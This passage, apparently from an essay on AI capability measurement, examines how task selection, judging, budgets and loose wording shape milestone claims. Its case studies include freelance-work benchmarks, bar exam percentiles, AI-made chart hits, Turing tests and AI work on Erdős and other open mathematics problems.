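The most direct way to separate progress from task selection is to fix the tasks first and give the same ones to each new model. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) do this with freelance work in *Remote Labor Index*. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and collected 550 projects that professionals had already completed. After checking these and adding others, they had 240 projects, which had taken people 28.9 hours on average. They keep 230 private, which makes it hard for a model to have memorized the answers.

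A fixed task set still reflects its builders' choices. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires client contact, takes months to judge, or is hard for evaluators to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Excluding client contact probably makes AI look better, while excluding back-end programming probably makes it look worse. The net effect is unclear, but it applies to every model, so it matters more for the level of scores than for their trend.

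When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent matched the professionals on 2.5% of projects. According to Scale Labs, the successes were concentrated in areas such as sound effects, logos and report writing, so a company looking for an easy success would have picked one of those. Choosing short projects wouldn't have helped, because success rates didn't fall for longer projects when the Center for AI Safety grouped the mid-2026 results by how long each project had taken a human.

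The rise from the first result to 41.3% in November 2026 is too large to be explained by chance. With 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for the first result and 35% to 48% for the last. The set of projects stayed the same, so a switch to easier ones can't explain the rise either.

Other choices remained open, however. The budget at launch was $30 a project, and the mid-2026 agents had a larger budget and a better harness. The leaderboard doesn't list any of the original agents with the new set-up, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the models alone. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* doesn't state the budget or harness behind the 41.3%. It gives most scores at the highest effort setting but this one at "high", and it doesn't include the model's scores on this benchmark at other settings.

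The choice of judge could have made an even bigger difference. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where it matched the human evaluators. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%. Human judgment is also uncertain. Scale Labs reports that its evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time by chance. The agreement rate would be more informative now that the best model passes 41%.

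The second example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked it among the most difficult benchmarks in their study. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The model also solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved. The later score is for a revised version of the set, but the revision could explain a rise of more than 90 points only if it had replaced nearly all the problems with easy ones.

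Both scores rose faster than the earlier model of task difficulty would predict. With growth of 0.55 units a year and a standard deviation of 0.5 in difficulty, a score of 2.5% should have risen to about 22% after 13 months, but the Remote Labor Index reached 41%. A score of 5% should have risen to about 36% after 14 months, but FrontierMath Tier 4 reached 97.6%. Either capability in these areas grew faster than the general trend, or the tasks were closer together in difficulty than the model assumed. Both explanations imply a shorter gap between the first success and the typical one. At the rates seen on these two benchmarks, the easiest of 100 tasks would be solved about 10 to 19 months before the average task, instead of the 2.3 years in the earlier table.

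Even when a benchmark's tasks are fixed, people can choose which benchmark to cite. The cited ones may have improved unusually fast, since a benchmark that barely moved would make a poor example of progress. Anthropic's table covers 14 benchmarks, and the new models beat their predecessors on all of them. The median score rose by about 24%, but the score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 131%, from 17.9% to 41.3%, the second-largest increase in the table. The score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, rose by only 7%, from 83.5% to 89.3%. However, failures fell more on OSWorld (35%) than on the Remote Labor Index (29%).

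## Case histories of milestone claims

Famous milestone claims attract critics who test alternative task choices, so their histories show how much one choice can change a result. They don't show how often this happens, because few people write about claims that held up under every alternative, and claims whose makers kept the alternatives private rarely get written about at all. Even if every famous claim involved a favourable choice, the share of ordinary claims that did could still be 5% or 95%.

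### GPT-4 and the February bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was 298, about half from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. The most common pass mark is 270.

OpenAI didn't document where GPT-4's bar exam percentile came from, and the exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. The figure matches a chart for people who took the very similar Illinois exam in February 2019. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score well below first-timers. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out what GPT-4's percentile would be among other groups of test-takers.

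| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve centred on the first-timers' average of 287.6, and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. (The abstract of the re-analysis gives the 48th percentile for people who passed, but the bell curve implies about the 45th.)

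VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. The 90th percentile may well be accurate for the February group, but a reader who hears "top 10% of test-takers" probably won't realize that most of that group had already failed the exam once. For a claim about lawyers, the natural comparison is with people who passed, and GPT-4 scored slightly below their median.

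GPT-4 still passed by 28 points, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 is large whichever group of test takers we compare them with. Among first-time takers, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. Martínez also found problems with the original grading of the essays, so the score is less certain than the table suggests.

The choice of exam mattered too. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, but 40 on the law school admission test and none on the writing part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. OpenAI published all of these results, but the bar exam got most of the attention. The two disputed bar exam percentiles are now mainly of historical interest and of little use to a law firm, because GPT-5 is about two years of progress ahead of GPT-4 on the common scale that Ho and colleagues built.

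### A number one that cost $3,000

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, a computer-generated cowboy singer, spent a second week at No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The Independent opened *The most downloaded country song in the US right now was made by AI* (2025) by saying that an AI-generated song had reached "the top of the charts" for the first time.

That chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy. The Independent found that the top song in a Billboard bulletin from early October had sold 3,000 copies. At 99 cents each, one person could have put a song at No. 1 for about $3,000, although the article doesn't report that anyone did.

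The result is quite different on other charts. Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025) points out that Morgan Wallen topped Billboard's more influential Hot Country Songs chart, which also counts streaming and radio play. The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated* quotes a Time article reporting that "Walk My Walk" did not appear on Spotify's or Apple Music's daily country streaming charts.

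A sceptic who mentions only the charts where the song was missing is also choosing a metric, one that leaves out Breaking Rust's audience on Spotify. Breaking Rust had 2.4 million monthly listeners there, while Jackson Dean, a human singer with a single climbing the country radio charts, had 1.6 million.

AI music had many chances to produce a hit. The Week reports that the streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is about 4.5 million in three months. Over a few months, Billboard counted at least six AI or AI-assisted artists on its charts. With millions of tracks and dozens of charts, a No. 1 somewhere was to be expected eventually. These numbers don't show that AI songs were worse than average, since most songs by people fail too.

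Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, judged the download record less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100, Billboard's main US chart. Within a year of that record, by early August 2026, "Rubberz" by the rapper Fenix Flexin had reached No. 58 there. According to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz"...* (2026), a producer showed how easily the music generator Treblo could imitate the song's vocals, and Treblo's own detector rated the track "very likely Treblo". Fenix Flexin spent months denying that he had used AI before admitting it, as Catlin reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer...* (2026). An earlier hit could also have used AI without anyone finding out, so a claim that a song is the "first" AI hit is uncertain.

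In November 2026, an AI-generated rock ballad spent three days at No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, a major South Korean music service, ahead of new releases by idol groups with powerful fan bases. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) calls it the first song with AI composition and vocals to top that chart. Two experienced producers had designed the lyrics and overall direction. Because $3,000 can't buy a hit on this chart, the dispute is about how much human help a song can have and still count as AI's work.

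### One paper out of three

In March 2025, Sakana AI announced that a paper by The AI Scientist v2 had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) described it as the first fully AI-generated paper to do so, as far as the company knew.

Success meant an average reviewer score above the workshop's threshold. The paper received a 6, a 7 and a 6, and Sakana AI says it outscored 55% of the human-written papers. Research & Development World (2025) counts only 43 submissions, three of them by AI, so 55% is about 22 papers. The company had decided beforehand to withdraw the paper if it passed, so the workshop never published it.

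A workshop is easier to get into than its parent conference. Workshops at these conferences typically accept around two-thirds of submissions, whereas ICLR's main programme accepted about a third in 2025. This workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, also welcomes papers about methods that didn't work, which helps a system that can run experiments but seldom finds an improvement. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that none of the three papers came near the standard of the main conference.

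The number of attempts matters even more. If each paper had a two-thirds chance of acceptance, like an average workshop submission, at least one of three would pass 96% of the time. If each had only a 20% chance, at least one would still pass 49% of the time. "An AI-written paper passed peer review" is therefore only about twice as likely to be true of the better system. The full result, one pass and two failures, slightly favours the weaker system, which would produce it 38% of the time, compared with 22% for the better one. Three papers are too few for either comparison to be strong evidence. Staff had also picked the three from a larger batch, so the number of attempts was higher.

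Autoscience claimed the same milestone, calling its system, Carl, the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl...*, reports that ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions. Luo and colleagues don't count Carl as fully automated, because human experts must check its work at three points before it can continue. Whether Sakana AI or Autoscience has the better claim therefore depends largely on whether the milestone requires full automation.

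The objection that the venue was too easy soon weakened. Luo and colleagues report that later in 2025 the main conference of ACL, a leading meeting on language technology, accepted a paper by another system, Zochi. Zochi also relied on human checks, so critics who wanted full automation could still object.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In the Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and predicted that, in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later organisers counted fooling 30% of judges as a pass, although Turing had not set that threshold.

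In June 2014, organisers from the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its odd English and gaps in knowledge.

Goostman beat the pass mark by one judge out of 30. A program that convinces a quarter of judges on average would convince at least ten out of 30 about 20% of the time. If all five programs that took part had been that good, at least one would have convinced ten or more judges about 67% of the time. At a similar event in 2012, Goostman convinced 29% of judges and just missed the pass mark.

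*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder format. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell them apart should pick the AI system half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

The 73% depended heavily on the instructions. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, the same model won only 36% of the time, which clearly fails the 50% standard but passes the 30% standard from 2014. The character could be a trick, like Goostman's age, or a fair way to get the best out of a model that normally talks like an assistant. I lean towards the second view if the claim is that AI *can* pass for human,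 since a scammer would write such instructions too. But 73% is misleading as a description of how GPT-4.5 normally behaves.

The judges were university students and people recruited online. Specialists who know a model's weak points might do better, as might anyone with two hours instead of five minutes. Still, the 2025 result is much stronger than the 2014 one, because Jones and Bergen asked judges to choose directly between a human and a machine, reported the versions that failed, and ran about a thousand conversations.

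### Games with an answer key

Players receive a video game as a program that a machine can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists have long tried to rebuild the source code, the readable version that programmers write. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that AI can now help individuals do work that used to take teams of volunteers years. In October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

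TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this task suits AI because a computer can check the result against the original. In the strictest projects, the hobbyist recompiles the rebuilt source code and compares the resulting program with the original byte by byte. If a piece doesn't match, the AI can see where it went wrong and try again. An AI with only a 5% chance of getting a piece right on each try would succeed at least once in 60 independent tries about 95% of the time, and the check would show which try was correct.

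The claim that "AI does in weeks what took programmers years" may therefore be accurate for this work but a poor guide to programming in general. Someone writing a new game has no original to compare it with and has to decide whether it is fun. The rebuilt code may also be less useful than a perfect match suggests, because the finished program usually doesn't preserve the original programmers' comments or most of the names they chose. Code can therefore match every byte and still be very hard for a person to understand.

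AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products are perhaps the closest test of how AI performs when its output can be checked less exactly against a reference. 404 Media describes the clones as mostly functional, which suggests the ability extends beyond tasks where the output must match byte for byte. But "mostly functional" software could still have faults that matter to people who use it for work.

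A rebuilt game is better evidence than many other single successes because it contains thousands of pieces of code, easy and hard, and a complete match means that the AI and its user got through all of them. The result is something like a claim about the success rate on the pieces of that game. A claim about the success rate across games would require counting the projects that people abandoned.

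### Contests that outsiders set

Contests leave AI companies with far fewer choices, because outsiders write new problems, set the scoring rules and provide the human comparison. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the top programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, and Google's system solved 10.

AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants, all school students, earned perfect scores. A year earlier, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems.

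A perfect score on a fixed set is strong evidence because every problem counts. A system with an independent 70% chance of solving each problem would solve all 12 only 1.4% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so 28% of the time, so a perfect score favours the better system by 20 to 1. If five companies had entered equally good systems and only the most successful had announced its result, the chances of an announced perfect score would rise to 7% and 81%. That still favours the better systems by 12 to 1, far more than a single announced success out of 100 tries would.

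The companies still chose which contests to enter, and those that did badly could keep quiet. Both contests use short, self-contained problems with known solutions, the kind of work where AI has improved fastest. Companies also set their own computing budgets, which can far exceed what a student has. OpenAI needed nine submissions for the hardest ICPC problem, although human teams may resubmit too. The results leave little doubt that AI can beat the best students at these contests, but they don't show how it would do on a problem that takes months to define.

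### Forecasting "a Top 40 song"

Forecasting questions often use the same loose wording as milestone claims. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and asked when AI would be able to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as an audio file. The typical answer was about 11 years, or around 2027.

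That sounds precise, but the songs of the past year give different answers depending on how we read the question.

| Reading of the question | Closest case | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 of any US sales chart | "Walk My Walk" | Yes, by November 2025 |
| Top 40 of the main US chart | "Rubberz" | Not by early August 2026, when its peak was No. 58 |
| Top 40 of a major chart in any country | The Melon No. 1 | Yes, by November 2026, with human help on the lyrics |
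| A typical AI song could reach the US Top 40 | None | No |

The phrase "good enough" is also a problem, because a song can meet that standard without reaching the chart. A brilliant song by an unknown artist can sell nothing, while "Rubberz", which Stereogum calls "genuinely terrible", had an established rapper behind it.

Two researchers could therefore agree completely about the future of AI and still give very different dates. One imagines the first lucky hit among millions of tracks, and the other imagines a system that writes hits whenever someone asks. With millions of candidates, the first hit could come years before the typical song is good enough. A survey that combines their answers will present part of this difference in how they read the question as uncertainty about AI.

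Loose wording also makes forecasts hard to score fairly, because people can choose the reading that suits their conclusion. Dating the milestone to November 2025, more than a year ahead of the typical forecast, supports the claim that experts underestimate AI. Someone arguing the opposite can set a later date by requiring a song to reach the top 40 of the Hot 100 with lyrics that no human wrote or edited.

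In 2002, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two men wrote down what would count. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must fool at least two of the judges and also do well when they rank all four candidates by how human they seem. GPT-4.5 was judged to be human 73% of the time in five-minute chats, but that doesn't settle the bet. The detailed rules stop either man from choosing an easier or harder test after seeing the results, though they don't make a two-hour conversation the right test of intelligence.

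## Open mathematics problems, where attempts have been counted

Companies that announce a success seldom reveal how many tasks they tried, but several groups have counted the attempts on open mathematics problems. These problems are on public lists, experts or a computer can check a proof, and some researchers have published their failures along with their successes. Many of the counts involve problems posed by Paul Erdős.

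### The uneven list of Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. He often offered a prize for the first solution, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for problems he considered hard or important. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom put a couple of hundred of Erdős's problems on a website, mainly to keep track of them himself. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

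Hundreds of tasks could therefore support the claim "AI solves Erdős problem". Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that Erdős problems meet no uniform standard, although the name suggests one, as "Millennium Prize Problem" does. Some have become central to whole subfields, while many others attracted little attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Even a problem that stayed open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt.

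"Open" can also just mean that Bloom's site has no solution on record, so an AI can help get a problem marked as solved by finding an existing proof. That is useful, but it is a different milestone from finding a new proof. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a paper published in 1977. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through an enhanced form of literature search.

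Counting rediscovered solutions along with new ones can change a success rate threefold. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site had listed as open. The team had found new solutions to four and old, forgotten solutions to nine more. Its success rate was 0.6% counting only new solutions and 1.9% counting both kinds.

### Tao's complaint and the January database

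In a post that month, Tao (2026) warned that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to report it, and that any reports they do make are less likely to spread. He praised the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for trying to fix this with a public database of attempts that included the failures. The database showed a true success rate on Erdős problems of only "a percentage point or two".

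A success rate of 1% to 2% on more than 600 open problems still gives about 6 to 12 solutions, enough for regular headlines. Tao called the total impressively large, but the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems, and he didn't yet see them as a sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

On *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, the site that hosts the database, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers attach labels such as "incorrect", "known", "trivial" or "accepted". The label "technicality" is for answers that address the wording of a problem but miss its point, so they are degenerate successes like Racter's book. The number of "solved" entries could therefore be much higher than the number of accepted ones. Outsiders can also contribute attempts, and they may be less keen to submit their failures.

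Tao returned to the subject in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The essay gives the general form of a claim about AI and mathematics: at some point, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, do some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" can be specified differently, so people who argue about whether AI can do research mathematics may well be arguing about different claims. Tao complained that most of the public evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions in which "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

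Some researchers had already reported their results more fully. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The success rate is 34% if only improvements count and 88% if ties count too, and readers can calculate either from the reported numbers.

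### Nine statements, seven problems or four

In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team, Tsoukalas and colleagues, announced that its best agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars each. The claim includes the number of problems attempted, and the agent had to write its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. However, the count doesn't show what kind of problems the nine were.

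The nine were formal statements, and one Erdős problem can produce several, because the volunteers who translate the problems often split one into parts or add weaker and stronger variants. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously settled. Bloom's site also lists a fifth as solved, although that depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent settled two of the three parts of a sixth and only a variant of the seventh, so both remain open.

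Nine out of 353 is 2.5%. Four out of 353 would be 1.1%, but that isn't a proper rate either, because it divides a number of problems by a number of statements. There must be fewer separate problems than statements, so the rate per problem would be higher than 1.1%. None of this casts doubt on the proofs.

If "a few hundred dollars" is the price of each attempt, each resolved statement cost about 39 times as much (353 / 9). At $300 an attempt, that is about $12,000.

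### Sixty-eight problems chosen for difficulty

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős in response to complaints like Tao's. In August 2026, Bloom went through the 652 open problems and picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. The final set has 68 conjectures, each written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture.

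Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. The gap may be partly luck, since a model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture would solve none about 13% of the time.

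Even this tightly controlled test involved a choice made after the results were in. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending at an older model's rates, and the real prices turned out to be about twice as high. By then, GPT-6 Astra had disproved a third conjecture at a real cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the score. They could have counted it by arguing that the model had stayed within the limit it was shown, which would have made the headline figure 4%.

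They also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using bigger budgets and different set-ups, and kept those results separate.

| What counts as solved | Conjectures out of 68 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, at most $300 at real prices | 2 | 3% |
| The same run, including the $405 solution | 3 | 4% |
| At least one success in any of Epoch's attempts with GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7% |
| A solution by anyone by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

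The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each in the official run. The two official successes weren't luck, since GPT-6 Astra solved one of those problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. All 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures failed. As with METR's software tasks, extra attempts helped with only a few problems between these extremes.

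The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions. Many of the 17 were in a large release by OpenAI in October. The 25% pools everyone's attempts, and nobody knows how many there were, so it isn't a score for any one system. But Bloom had fixed the list in August, so nobody could have added the easy problems afterwards.

The 3% probably understates what GPT-6 Astra can do in mathematics, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model refuted a famous Erdős conjecture in May, its proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of those lines formalized a known theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

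The choice of problems can also lower AI's score. By August, hobbyists and companies had been trying AI on the Erdős problems for most of a year, and Bloom chose only from those still open. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five problems of the same calibre. Adding those to both the successes and the total would raise the score from 2 of 68 (3%) to between 5 of 71 (7%) and 7 of 73 (10%). The adjustment is rough, since other systems solved those problems under other conditions, but it shows how much excluding solved problems can reduce a low score.

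Bloom's taste also matters, as he readily admits. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new insight might conceivably settle all seven. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. That number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility has its own entry. Proving that it is 5 would settle all three and add more than four percentage points to a score.

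### First Proof

Nobody can be sure how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gets around this by using problems that their contributors have recently solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors wrote down in advance how hard they thought their problems were. One problem had taken a few hours to solve, and another had taken four to five months.

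The organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness, and academic teams supplied the other three, which were harnesses built around commercial models. Because of an error at OpenAI's end, one harness had no answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 submissions instead of 40. Thirty experts reviewed these without knowing which system had written them, and a submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

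| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems that at least one system solved | 7 of 10 |
| Problems that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved | 6 of 10 |
| Problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved alone | 5 of 10 |
| Problems that all four systems solved | 1 of 10 |
| Submissions that passed | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Submissions rated essentially flawless | 5 of 39 (13%) |

"AI solves 7 of 10 research problems" is true only of the four systems combined. To get that result, someone would have to run all four and then work out which answers to believe. ProofCouncil might well have solved seven alone without the technical fault on Problem 6, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and explained that some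 answers were borderline.

Solutions could meet that pass mark despite poor scholarship. On Problem 2, three systems passed by adapting a published proof of a similar result. Some of their solutions followed it line by line in places, even keeping its labels, without crediting it for that part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would have flagged such a paper for plagiarism if a human had submitted it. These solutions passed with minor revisions because Abouzaid and colleagues had told reviewers to put correctness first.

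Screening made the set harder for AI. Before the test, contributors gave their problems to several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten that made the final list. The organisers dropped two other candidates, one because a model's answer immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. If both had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved them, its score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67% instead of 60%. Screening had a much larger effect on the scores of the models used for it because, as with Humanity's Last Exam, the filter guaranteed them 0%. A chart comparing that with the newer systems' 50% or 60% would exaggerate progress. Other choices helped the AI systems, such as including only problems known to have a short solution.

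The news coverage compared AI with people, and the choice of problems decided the result. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the systems fell short of top mathematicians, but no human took the test. People had solved all ten problems because only solved problems were included, and each contributor had solved only their own. It seems very unlikely that any one mathematician could have solved six of the ten problems, which came from ten different fields, in the 24 hours the systems had. The test was also limited to publicly available models, so the companies' best internal models didn't take part.

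The third batch followed in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. These scores again exclude citation quality. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so at most four could have passed if adequate citations had also been required. First Proof says ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, although the editors credited it with six at the time, which would make the increase three. Part of the rise could come from an easier set of problems, and with only ten in each batch, the margin of error is wide.

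GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on three demanding mathematics tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads on mathematics with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have answers their authors already know. The model scored 70% on First Proof's unpublished research problems, and its pre-release version scored 3% on Bloom's 68. All three are rate claims with a published denominator, so reporting a rate does not by itself protect against task selection. Readers also need to know who chose the tasks and what they left out.

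### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems across mathematics. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the event became known as the "Mathpocalypse" and shocked even the most adamant sceptics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). These were 0.4% of the total, and their withdrawal hardly affects the overall result.

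Unusually for a company announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, puts that number at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made at least partial progress on about 9% of the problems (372). The share it fully solved must be lower, because the 372 include partial progress. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would overstate the success rate at 18%, because there were almost two manuscripts for each of the 372 problems.

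OpenAI also reports that the average result it published took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took as long, the total was about 32 hours for each problem with a result (3 × 4,000 / 372), which is still very little for research mathematics.

A 9% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the questions, since 4,000 obscure ones would be much easier to solve than 4,000 famous ones. But it is far more informative than the usual report of a single success.

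### From the easy end to famous problems

In January 2026, it was reasonable to think that AI was solving only the easier problems that mathematicians had neglected. Tao's figures supported that view, and Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a measure of AI progress. He writes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

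Later successes were on harder problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. In August, GPT-6 Astra disproved the first problem on Bloom's list, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

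Picking easy tasks can't explain these results the way it explains the January ones. Even if a company chooses which success to announce, it can't make a problem famous after the fact. Bloom notes that there were already numerous papers and partial results on the unit distance problem and two others that AI solved, so their difficulty was on record long before any AI attempted them. There are also far fewer famous problems than obscure ones. A weak system that tries hundreds of obscure problems has a good chance of solving at least one, but it would probably solve none of the famous problems even if it tried them all.

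More successes followed the early ones, as the simple model of task difficulty would suggest. In that model, a system that can do 1.5% of a class of tasks in January can do about 9% by October. The close match with OpenAI's 9% is partly a coincidence, since OpenAI's 4,000 problems weren't the Erdős problems and its count includes partial progress. The better evidence is Bloom's fixed list, where the number of solved problems rose from none to 17 in about two months.

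Selection still affects which famous problems are solved first. A problem can be famous because people find it hard, and AI may find it easier for reasons nobody could see in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Mathematicians had generally believed the unit distance conjecture, so perhaps few were looking for a counterexample. In two of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions from Bloom's list, the answer was again the opposite of what Erdős had expected. If AI does especially well on problems where experts expected the wrong answer, the first famous problems it solves will tend to be of that kind, and it may take longer on those where the experts are right and the proof is very hard. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list were still open.

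## Preregistering a capability test

Bloom fixed his list of 68 conjectures before AI systems began to solve them. An evaluator can also fix the other choices behind a milestone claim before the test begins, by writing them all into a plan and filing it with someone who will date it. The plan lets readers see which choices came before the results, though it doesn't make the test a good one.

### Writing the plan

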